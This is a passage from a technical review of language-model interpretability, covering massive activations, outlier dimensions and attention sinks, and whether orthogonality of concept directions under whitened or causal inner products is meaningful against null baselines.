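*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive value as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a middle layer are massive. They occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

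Sun, Chen and colleagues also found ten outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, using an older definition that requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens in more than a quarter of the layers. None of the ten is coordinate 1415 or 2533, where the massive activations occur. Dropping the two affected tokens would therefore remove every massive activation but keep all ten outlier dimensions.

Dropping the first token does not always remove massive activations either. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B they occur only at that token, but in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B they also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". This may partly explain why excluding the first position changed Delisle and Tan's results so much for Llama and so little for Qwen.

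Massive activations and outlier dimensions also distort different statistics. A value of 2,600 at one token in 4,096 raises its coordinate's mean by only 0.6 but its variance by about 1,650, while ordinary coordinates have variances below 1. Massive activations can therefore dominate the principal components while hardly affecting the average cosine between random tokens. A nearly constant outlier dimension does the opposite, because its mean is large but its variance is small. Comparing a coordinate's median magnitude across tokens with its maximum usually shows which problem a dataset has.

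### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva et al. (2021, *BERT Busters*) examined the learned gains and shifts of the LayerNorm that ends each BERT layer. They flagged coordinates where both the gain and the shift were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768, 308 and 381, and up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in them.

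They then set the gain and shift of both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's roughly 110 million weights. The prediction loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas zeroing 48 randomly chosen weights of the same type raised it only to 2.31. In a model already fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, zeroing the original 48 weights lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, but zeroing them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4 points. So a trained model can depend heavily on a coordinate even if other coordinates could replace it after a little more training.

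Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the magnitude of a token's value in coordinates 308 and 381 correlates with how common the token is in text like BERT's training data. For coordinate 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, however, the correlation was strong in early layers, while disabling the coordinate hurt word prediction most in late ones, so frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

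Disabling both coordinates also removed a common attention pattern, in which most tokens attend to the same few tokens, such as punctuation and the markers at the start and end of BERT's input. This was an early sign that extreme values and attention are connected.

Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in a protein model or in the speech model Wav2Vec, and suggested that small vocabularies might be the reason. But XLSR-53, a speech transformer from the same family as Wav2Vec, has an extremely large coordinate. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if disabling it harms the model.

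### How a massive activation forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations, or spikes, through Llama and Qwen models:

1. An early MLP writes the spike. In Llama 2 7B, this is the MLP of layer 2. Before it, the affected token's values are of ordinary size.
2. The residual stream carries the spike through the middle layers. These add values that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the affected coordinates, so the spike hardly changes.
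3. A late layer cancels the spike by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 31 (out of 32) does this.

The spike therefore affects measurements in the middle of the network, where researchers often look for concepts, much more than measurements at the output.

#### The quadratic amplifier

The MLP in these models computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

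where $x$ is the normalized activation, the $W$s are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its input only slightly. If we ignore it, the MLP multiplies two linear functions of $x$, so each output coordinate $k$ is a quadratic function $x^\top S_k\, x$, where the symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. In the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is far larger than the rest. With $s$ as the corresponding unit eigenvector, this leaves

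$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\, \cos^2(s, x).$$

The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$. (The paper prints $\sqrt{d}\cos$ here instead of $d\cos^2$, apparently by mistake.)

An input unrelated to $s$ typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with it, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. Llama 2 7B has $d = 4{,}096$, so an input with a cosine of 0.5 with $s$ produces an output of $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. The MLP therefore greatly amplifies tokens that point along $s$ and has little effect on others. All the spiking coordinates have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

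The first token points along $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map tends to turn it toward $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first, but they rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect.

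#### Corrections and exceptions

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption about SiLU in six models and found it approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.23.

In Mao and colleagues' explanation, one large coordinate in the MLP's input is enough to produce massive activations. If that coordinate has a large value $t$, then $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ and $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ both grow in proportion to $t$. SiLU removes the negative entries and keeps the positive ones, so the output grows in proportion to $t^2$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B the trigger is coordinate 894, which averages about 8.8 at the first token. To test this, they fed the MLP random inputs and moved the largest value into different coordinates. The output contained massive values when that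 value was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

Both explanations involve a fixed trigger and quadratic growth, so Mao and colleagues' result corrects the derivation more than the overall explanation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that normalization also contributes. In Qwen3-4B, the learned gains of the RMSNorm just before the critical MLP already enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors.

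Some models don't follow this pattern. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, examined 24 recent models and training checkpoints, 20 of which had at least one massive activation by the 2024 definition. In Qwen2.5 the largest values jump suddenly and then stay level, but in Gemma and Qwen3.5 they grow gradually with depth. The peaks range from the hundreds in Qwen3.5 to about 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They do not simply grow with model size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, had a peak about 1/23 as large as that of the similarly sized Qwen3-32B.

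### From spikes to attention sinks

The next layer normalizes the activation before using it, which shrinks the spike. Suppose a token has values of 2,600 and −1,500 in two coordinates and about ±0.5 in the other 4,094. RMSNorm divides all of them by their root mean square, which is about 47. The two large values become 55 and −32, and the rest shrink to about ±0.01, compared with about ±1 at an ordinary token.

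Since the spiking coordinates stay in almost fixed proportion to one another, the next layer receives nearly the same vector from every token with a spike. In this example, two such tokens have a cosine of about 0.9999 even if their other 4,094 coordinates are unrelated. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosines close to 1 between such tokens in Llama 2 7B. This probably also explains why first-position tokens in GPT-2 had cosines above 0.99.

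A probe may find information about a concept in the small coordinates of a token with extreme activations, such as the first token. But that information reaches the next layer about 100 times weaker than it would from an ordinary token, so a successful probe at the first token is poor evidence that later layers use the concept there.

A nearly constant input also produces a nearly constant key. In some attention heads, the queries of most tokens match this key better than they match ordinary keys, so these heads direct much of their attention to the token with the spike, regardless of that token's meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

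Attention also computes a value vector for each token and adds these vectors to its output, weighted by how much attention each token receives. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the contribution from tokens with massive activations is nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts. They therefore describe massive activations as an implicit bias. A bias is a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

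The order in which spikes and sinks appear is consistent with spikes causing sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of LLaMA-3.2-1B. When they made it strongly negative, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to 46%. But values down to −2.5 left the share near 89%, so returning the coordinate to an ordinary level did not weaken the sink.

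### What happens when researchers change the values

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2-7B needs its massive activations by setting four of them to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, became infinite. Setting four ordinary activations to zero had no effect. But when they replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts, perplexity did not change. The model therefore needed these activations to be large, but not to vary slightly from text to text.

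Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
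| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless in every model tested, so they seem to be nearly constant across models. But models differ in how much they need them. Zeroing them destroys the performance of Mistral and LLaMA but hardly affects Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B, GPT-2 or OPT-6.7B. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. Models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay level and then vanish suddenly tended to be harmed most, with exceptions.

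### Outlier dimensions that favor frequent words

Outlier dimensions in the last layer affect the output more directly. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value over 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38 of them in each of eight models.

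Macocco and colleagues set all 36 of Pythia-12B's outlier dimensions, out of 5,120 in total, to zero. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random dimensions made almost no difference. The drop is much larger than Timkey and van Schijndel's removal of single dimensions from GPT-2 would suggest. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also increased the number of different tokens the model predicted, from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the 36 outlier dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the".

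A model scores each possible next token with a dot product, so we can calculate how much any set of coordinates contributes to the score. In Pythia, the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the" when the model predicted "the", and about as much when it predicted "States". In the second case, the other coordinates added more to the score of "States". The outlier dimensions therefore act almost like a constant added to the scores of common words, which the other coordinates outweigh when the context favors a different word.

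Five of the eight models behaved this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. StableLM-12B's accuracy fell by 19 points, but its predictions became less varied instead of more varied. Pythia's result is also the opposite of what Puccetti and colleagues saw in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different architectures and definitions may explain the discrepancy.

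Pythia already overpredicted common words after 500 training steps, when it had only one outlier dimension. The tendency therefore came first and only later became concentrated in a few coordinates. Most of the last-layer outlier dimensions in these models were not outliers in earlier layers, so analysts need to identify outliers separately for each layer they study.

### Can the spikes be designed away?

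Zeroing massive activations shows whether a trained model depends on them, but not whether a model trained differently would need them. To find out, researchers have to change the architecture and retrain.

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value, which it could use as an explicit bias. The model trained equally well and developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that this remedy doesn't work in every architecture.

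Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each attention or MLP block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
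| RMSNorm replaced with DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates that can switch attention heads off depending on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Trained only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

With DynamicTanh, sinks became more common although massive activations almost vanished. Training only on long contexts made the largest activation grow tenfold, while sinks became rare. The two therefore usually occur together because of standard design and training choices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations are an artifact of standard transformers normalizing activations before each block but letting the residual stream grow without limit. They see sinks as a way for an attention head to ignore distant tokens, which is unnecessary if the model has a gate to do this.

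Weakening the effect of spikes can even help slightly. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates with the largest normalization gains before attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which made the first token's vector less rigid. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

#### The case for a function

Others argue that training produces massive activations because they are useful. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes one proposal, that a very large activation at the sink protects it from the gradients that accumulate there during training. It does so because the backward pass through a normalization step shrinks gradients in proportion to the size of the activation. In the study behind this proposal, weakening gradients through the value vectors suppressed massive activations, while the sinks remained. This supports the idea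 that massive activations play a role in training, but it also shows that another mechanism can fill that role.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) lists further arguments, including a proof that transformers with standard attention need sinks for one class of tasks. The proof doesn't show that these models need massive activations, because sinks can exist without them.

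Vemula also tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to serve as both workspace and answer. The experiment used a modified transformer with two streams: a scratch stream that layers can write to and erase, and a protected stream that they can only add to. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from the protected stream alone. If the conflict between the two roles caused the extreme values, the protected stream should have stayed free of them.

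Instead, the model developed an outlier at the first token. In a model with 290 million parameters, the most prominent coordinate of the protected stream was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. Penalizing additions to the protected stream more strongly raised the ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the model needs the feature and rebuilds it wherever it reads out its answer.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The protected stream receives transformed copies of the scratch stream, which has an outlier in the same coordinate, so the protected stream's outlier may have come from there. The outlier was also only 7 times the median coordinate, far below the usual threshold of 1,000. In the standard model used for comparison, the largest coordinate was about as large at other tokens as at the first, which makes it an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation.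 Vemula trained each model only once, and all of them predicted text about equally well.

The evidence suggests that standard transformers benefit from attention sinks or an explicit substitute, such as a gate, but do not need extreme values to produce them. Many trained models still depend on the extreme values they learned.

### Why an important coordinate may be uninformative

Setting a value to zero removes both its mean and its variation, while replacing it with its mean removes only the variation. A coordinate can distinguish two texts only if its value differs between them. A coordinate that equals 2,600 at the first token of both French and English texts can't distinguish the two languages, even if the model's performance collapses without it, but it still dominates the cosine between those tokens.

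Replacing the coordinate with its mean is harmless, which shows that its variation around the mean hardly affects predictions. That variation could still contain a trace of a particular concept. Researchers would have to test for this with a probe on that coordinate, much as Holmström and colleagues tested whole directions for a text's language.

Outlier dimensions are harder to dismiss because many of them vary from token to token, and researchers have linked that variation to word frequency, punctuation and position. Variation of this kind can be mistaken for a concept. If a dataset's texts about honesty use more common words than its texts about deception, a coordinate that tracks word frequency will separate the two groups without representing honesty.

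Researchers calculate cosine similarities from a copy of the activations, so leaving a coordinate out does not affect the model. The damage from zeroing that coordinate in the model is therefore no reason to keep it in the calculation. Whether to leave it out depends on whether it distinguishes texts with the concept from otherwise similar texts without it.

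## When does near-orthogonality of two concept directions mean anything?

Two unrelated directions can be nearly orthogonal in one space and strongly aligned in another. A cosine of 0.02 or 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosines between unrelated directions in the same space. This null baseline depends on how evenly variance is distributed across directions and on which inner product defines the angles.

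### What chance produces

Isotropic vectors have the same variance in every direction. The squared components of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, and if the vector is isotropic, each averages $1/d$ by symmetry. Its cosine with any fixed direction is its component along that direction, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. In Gemma-2B, where $d$ is 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022.

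Now let $x$ and $y$ be independent, centered vectors with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their principal components. The cross terms in $(x \cdot y)^2$ average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,(x \cdot y)^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i.$$

If all the vectors have roughly the same length, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos^2(x,y) \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{k},$$

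where $k$ is the participation ratio. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt k$, which equals $1/\sqrt d$ only when the variances are equal.

Suppose that 2,047 of 2,048 coordinates have variance 1, and that the last is +45.2 or −45.2 with equal probability. The last coordinate has half the total variance, so $k$ is about 4 and the cosines have a spread of about 0.5. It adds 0.5 to the cosine of two vectors if it has the same sign in both and subtracts 0.5 if the signs differ, while the other 2,047 coordinates together typically add or subtract only 0.01.

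In the isotropic space, a cosine of 0.02 is unremarkable because most unrelated pairs have cosines about that close to zero, while a cosine of 0.5 would be 23 standard deviations from zero. In the space with the two-valued coordinate, half of all unrelated pairs have a cosine of about 0.5, and a cosine of 0.02 would be very surprising. Anyone who used $1/\sqrt d$ as the standard deviation in that space would mistake a cosine of 0.5 for overwhelming evidence of a shared concept.

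The participation ratio gives the scale of chance cosines but not their distribution. If the last coordinate followed a Gaussian distribution with the same variance, the cosines would fill the range between the two extremes. The lengths of the vectors would also vary, and the true spread would be about 0.34 instead of 0.5. To get the exact spread, scale every vector to length 1 before calculating the averages:

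$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos^2(x,y) = \sum_i c_i^2, \qquad c_i \text{ the eigenvalues of } \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right].$$

Massive activations can push the ordinary participation ratio close to 1, so the exact version is safer when the data contain them, as it is for the average cosine.

Concept directions are usually differences between activations, so the mean offset cancels. But the difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of one activation. This doubles all the variances and leaves $k$ unchanged, so this baseline stays as wide as before.

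### Why predictions leave the angles open

A measured baseline still presupposes an inner product, and as Park and colleagues pointed out, a model's predictions do not determine one. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final activation after text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the vector of word $y$ in the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to score possible next words. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

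$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y')\big)}.$$

The predictions don't change if we replace every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$. They also don't change if we add the same vector to every $\gamma$, because this adds the same amount to every word's score, which cancels in the softmax. The predictions therefore don't determine the origin of the word vectors.

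For example, suppose that changing a word from male to female moves its vector along $(1,0)$, and that translating it from English into French moves it along $(1,1)$. The cosine between these directions is 0.71. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns them into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose cosine is 0, and the transformed model makes exactly the same predictions. Some invertible matrix will do this for any two directions that are not parallel.

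However, one kind of orthogonality does not depend on $A$. Adding a vector $v$ to the final activation changes the log-odds of word $y_1$ against word $y_0$ by

$$v \cdot \big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big).$$

This pairs a displacement of the activation with a difference between word vectors, so the two transformations cancel. If the result is zero, adding $v$ does not change the relative odds of the two words. A zero product between two displacements, or between two word differences, is meaningful only relative to a chosen inner product.

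### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues base their choice of inner product on causal separability. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word can't be translated into both languages at once. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore part of the definition, and the empirical question is whether an independently estimated inner product has this property.

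To find a candidate, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If we draw a word at random from the list of all words and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (The same might not hold for words drawn from real French texts, which could be mostly about men.) Given enough separable concepts to span the space, this assumption ties the inner product to the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the word vectors. It leaves $d$ scale factors undetermined. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1, which gives

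$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'.$$

This amounts to whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening replaces $\gamma(y)$ with

$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma\big),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average word vector, so that the new vectors have equal variance in all directions and no correlations. In the toy case with text length and language, whitening would halve the length coordinate, and the four centered activations would become $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. Two texts that share either their length or their language would then have a cosine of 0, and two that share neither would have a cosine of −1.

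Whitening also shrinks the cosines expected by chance. Once all variances are equal, the participation ratio is $d$, and the cosine between two unrelated directions typically has magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$. Most unrelated directions are therefore nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts are causally separable, so only cosines well away from zero are informative.

#### Results in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

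Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, estimating each direction from 4 to 63 word pairs. Most concept directions were nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product. Most of the exceptions were between related concepts. The ten verb-form concepts overlapped with each other, as did the four language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with three of the language pairs but not with French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules.

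Some of the overlap among verb forms may arise because their examples reuse the same verbs, such as "accept/accepts" and "accept/accepted". If the three word vectors were random, orthogonal and equally long, the two differences would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "accept". The overlap between capitalization and languages is better evidence, since it has no such obvious explanation.

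Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under ordinary cosines. Park and colleagues suggest that the model's word vectors may already be close to isotropic. Whitening helped most clearly with the direction for word frequency, measured with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". This direction had high ordinary cosines with many concepts it should be separable from, and whitening made those cosines much smaller. A few high-variance directions that track frequency would produce this pattern. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines did not reflect the meanings of the concepts, but the causal inner product still did.

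Park and colleagues also tested the theory by changing activations. If $\bar\gamma_W$ is the word-vector direction for concept $W$, the corresponding displacement of the activation is $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. Adding the male-to-female displacement after prompts such as "Long live the" raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". This result is stronger evidence than a small cosine between two concept directions, because it depends on a dot product that is the same for every choice of $A$.

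### Do hierarchies make concepts orthogonal?

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, there is no list of word pairs that differ only in being about an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They look for a vector $\ell_w$ that has the same positive dot product with every whitened word vector in category $w$ and a dot product of zero with all other words. The dot product must be the same across the category because, if "cat" scored higher than "dog" on the animal vector, adding that vector to an activation would make the text more about cats as well as more about animals.

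They then fix the length of $\ell_w$ by setting its square equal to the shared dot product. For a parent category $w$, such as animals, and subcategories $z$, $z_0$ and $z_1$, such as mammals and birds, the theory yields

$$\ell_w \perp (\ell_z - \ell_w), \qquad \ell_w \perp (\ell_{z_1} - \ell_{z_0}).$$

Both relations are based on the idea that raising the probability of animals in general should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. A further relation is that the difference between the vectors for two parent categories, such as animals and plants, is orthogonal to the difference between those for mammals and birds. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as the polytope whose corners are the category vectors, so three categories form a triangle.

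They tested the theory on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. To estimate each vector, they used a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction that separates a category's words from the others while giving its members similar scores. The cosines between $\ell_w$ and $\ell_z - \ell_w$ were close to zero across the hierarchy, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

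The plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds often changed for individual pairs of words. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors and measured these effects on the same words, which is less convincing than a test on new words.

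### Would nonsense categories do the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2025 blog post, that orthogonality and polytopes appear almost everywhere after whitening. They ran the original code on two new sets of categories. The first contained emotions, such as joy, sadness and fear. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal in their plots, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The second contained five meaningless categories, which mixed words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and these also showed the orthogonality and formed polytopes. The animal categories did too when the researchers replaced Gemma's word vectors with random, untrained ones.

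Their explanation is clearest in a model with only six tokens, $a$ to $f$, and six dimensions. Suppose that the token vectors have length 1 and are all orthogonal. Now invent a hierarchy: $a$, $b$ and $c$ are "bleggs", and $d$, $e$ and $f$ are "rubes". Among the bleggs, $a$ is a "lant" and $b$ is a "nant". Represent each category by the mean of its token vectors:

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c), \quad \ell_{\text{rube}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(d+e+f), \quad \ell_{\text{lant}} = a, \quad \ell_{\text{nant}} = b.$$

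These vectors satisfy the hierarchy relations, although the categories are arbitrary. Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of means, which breaks the first relation:

| Quantity | Means | Sums | Means after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| blegg · (lant − blegg) | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| blegg · (lant − nant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine of lant and nant | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

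Using class means fixes the error, so it does not undermine their argument. The last column corrects another detail. Whitening starts by subtracting the mean of all the token vectors, which leaves six vectors in a five-dimensional space. Each has a squared length of 5/6 and a dot product of −1/6 with every other, so their pairwise cosines are −0.2. The hierarchy relations still hold because they require only equal lengths and equal dot products between different tokens.

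Whitening can't make all of a real model's token vectors orthogonal, because there are far more tokens than dimensions (about 256,000 versus 2,048 in Gemma-2B). But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02, so Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations should still hold approximately for almost any hierarchy.

Polytopes are even easier to obtain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and in 2,048 dimensions a few category vectors will almost never line up by accident. A polytope is therefore no evidence that the categories are meaningful. The theory also makes a stronger prediction, that the words in each category cluster at that category's corner. In Gemma, the words are somewhat scattered around the corners.

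The emotion example is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because the theory doesn't predict that the category vectors for joy and sadness are opposite. In the theory, joy and sadness are both subcategories of emotion, and a text about feelings can raise the probability of words for both. Their category vectors should therefore share a component, and the opposition between them appears in the difference $\ell_{\text{joy}} - \ell_{\text{sadness}}$. If the two category vectors are orthogonal, that is still a problem for the theory, because they should be similar.

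### What the published baselines show

The ICLR 2025 version of the hierarchy paper reports two baselines that test different things, one with random parents and one with shuffled word vectors.

In the random-parent baseline, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines were then far from zero, and they took this as a sign that the original orthogonality was not just a product of high dimensions. But this baseline would be far from zero even if all the category vectors were random. Suppose that $\ell_z$ and the random parent $\ell_p$ are orthogonal and have equal length. Then

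$$\cos(\ell_z - \ell_p,\ \ell_p) = \frac{0 - \|\ell_p\|^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\|\ell_p\|\,\|\ell_p\|} \approx -0.71,$$

simply because $\ell_p$ occurs on both sides with opposite signs. The random-parent baseline therefore does not answer the objection.

For the shuffled baseline, Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the word vectors to words, which destroys any link between geometry and meaning. The cosines stayed close to zero, which confirms the central point of the objection. The paper gives the reason in an appendix. Suppose a parent category, such as animals, has $N$ words whose vectors are random and nearly orthogonal, each with squared length $d$. The parent's mean vector then has squared length $d/N$. Its dot product with the mean of any subset of those words, such as mammals, is also $d/N$, so the difference between the two means is orthogonal to the parent's mean. The orthogonality arises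 because every word on the list of mammals is also on the list of animals.

To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from an independently chosen 70% of the category's words, so the mammal sample was no longer a subset of the animal sample. The cosines stayed near zero for the real word vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues call −0.2 highly nontrivial in so many dimensions and conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

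The same calculation explains the −0.2. With random vectors, each mean is only sampling noise. Using 70% of the words raises the expected squared length of the parent's mean from $d/N$ to $d/(0.7N)$, but its expected dot product with the child's mean stays at $d/N$. The resulting cosine is −0.24 for a child with half of the parent's words and −0.19 for one with a third. This calculation uses class means instead of the discriminant method, but Park and colleagues treat the two as similar when they explain the shuffled result.

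Real word vectors don't show this drop because words in the same category share something that a 70% sample recovers. The split test is therefore evidence that the categories have stable directions, but not that the angles between those directions are special.

Two other results support stable directions more directly. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the remaining 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0, but with shuffled vectors the held-out members also scored near 0. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds also had similar vectors in Gemma, but nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling.

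Park and colleagues say that the theory predicts this similarity between siblings, because each contains the parent's vector. The six-token example shows that the orthogonality relations alone do not imply it. Both "lant" and "nant" contain the "blegg" vector, yet their cosine is 0 because their remaining parts point in partly opposite directions, which cancels the overlap. The similarity between siblings in Gemma's word vectors is therefore a separate finding from the orthogonality relations, and random vectors do not reproduce it.

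When Park and colleagues centered Gemma's word vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parents and child-parent differences were no longer close to zero. This fits the null baseline, since chance cosines are larger in an anisotropic space. It also means that the orthogonality depends on both the model and the chosen inner product.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the geometry of the hierarchy from how often words appear near each other, without relying on exact orthogonality. It predicts that the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate finer subcategories. This pattern occurs in both Word2Vec and large language models. The prediction is stricter than near-orthogonality because it specifies which components should separate which categories.

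The causal inner product also applies only to the last layer and to concepts that a single token can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example that Park and colleagues' method cannot handle, "Babe Ruth" as a kind of "baseball player". The paper instead uses a linear map from the child concept's activation in an earlier layer to the parent concept's activation in a later one.

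### Does whitening help to match concepts across languages?

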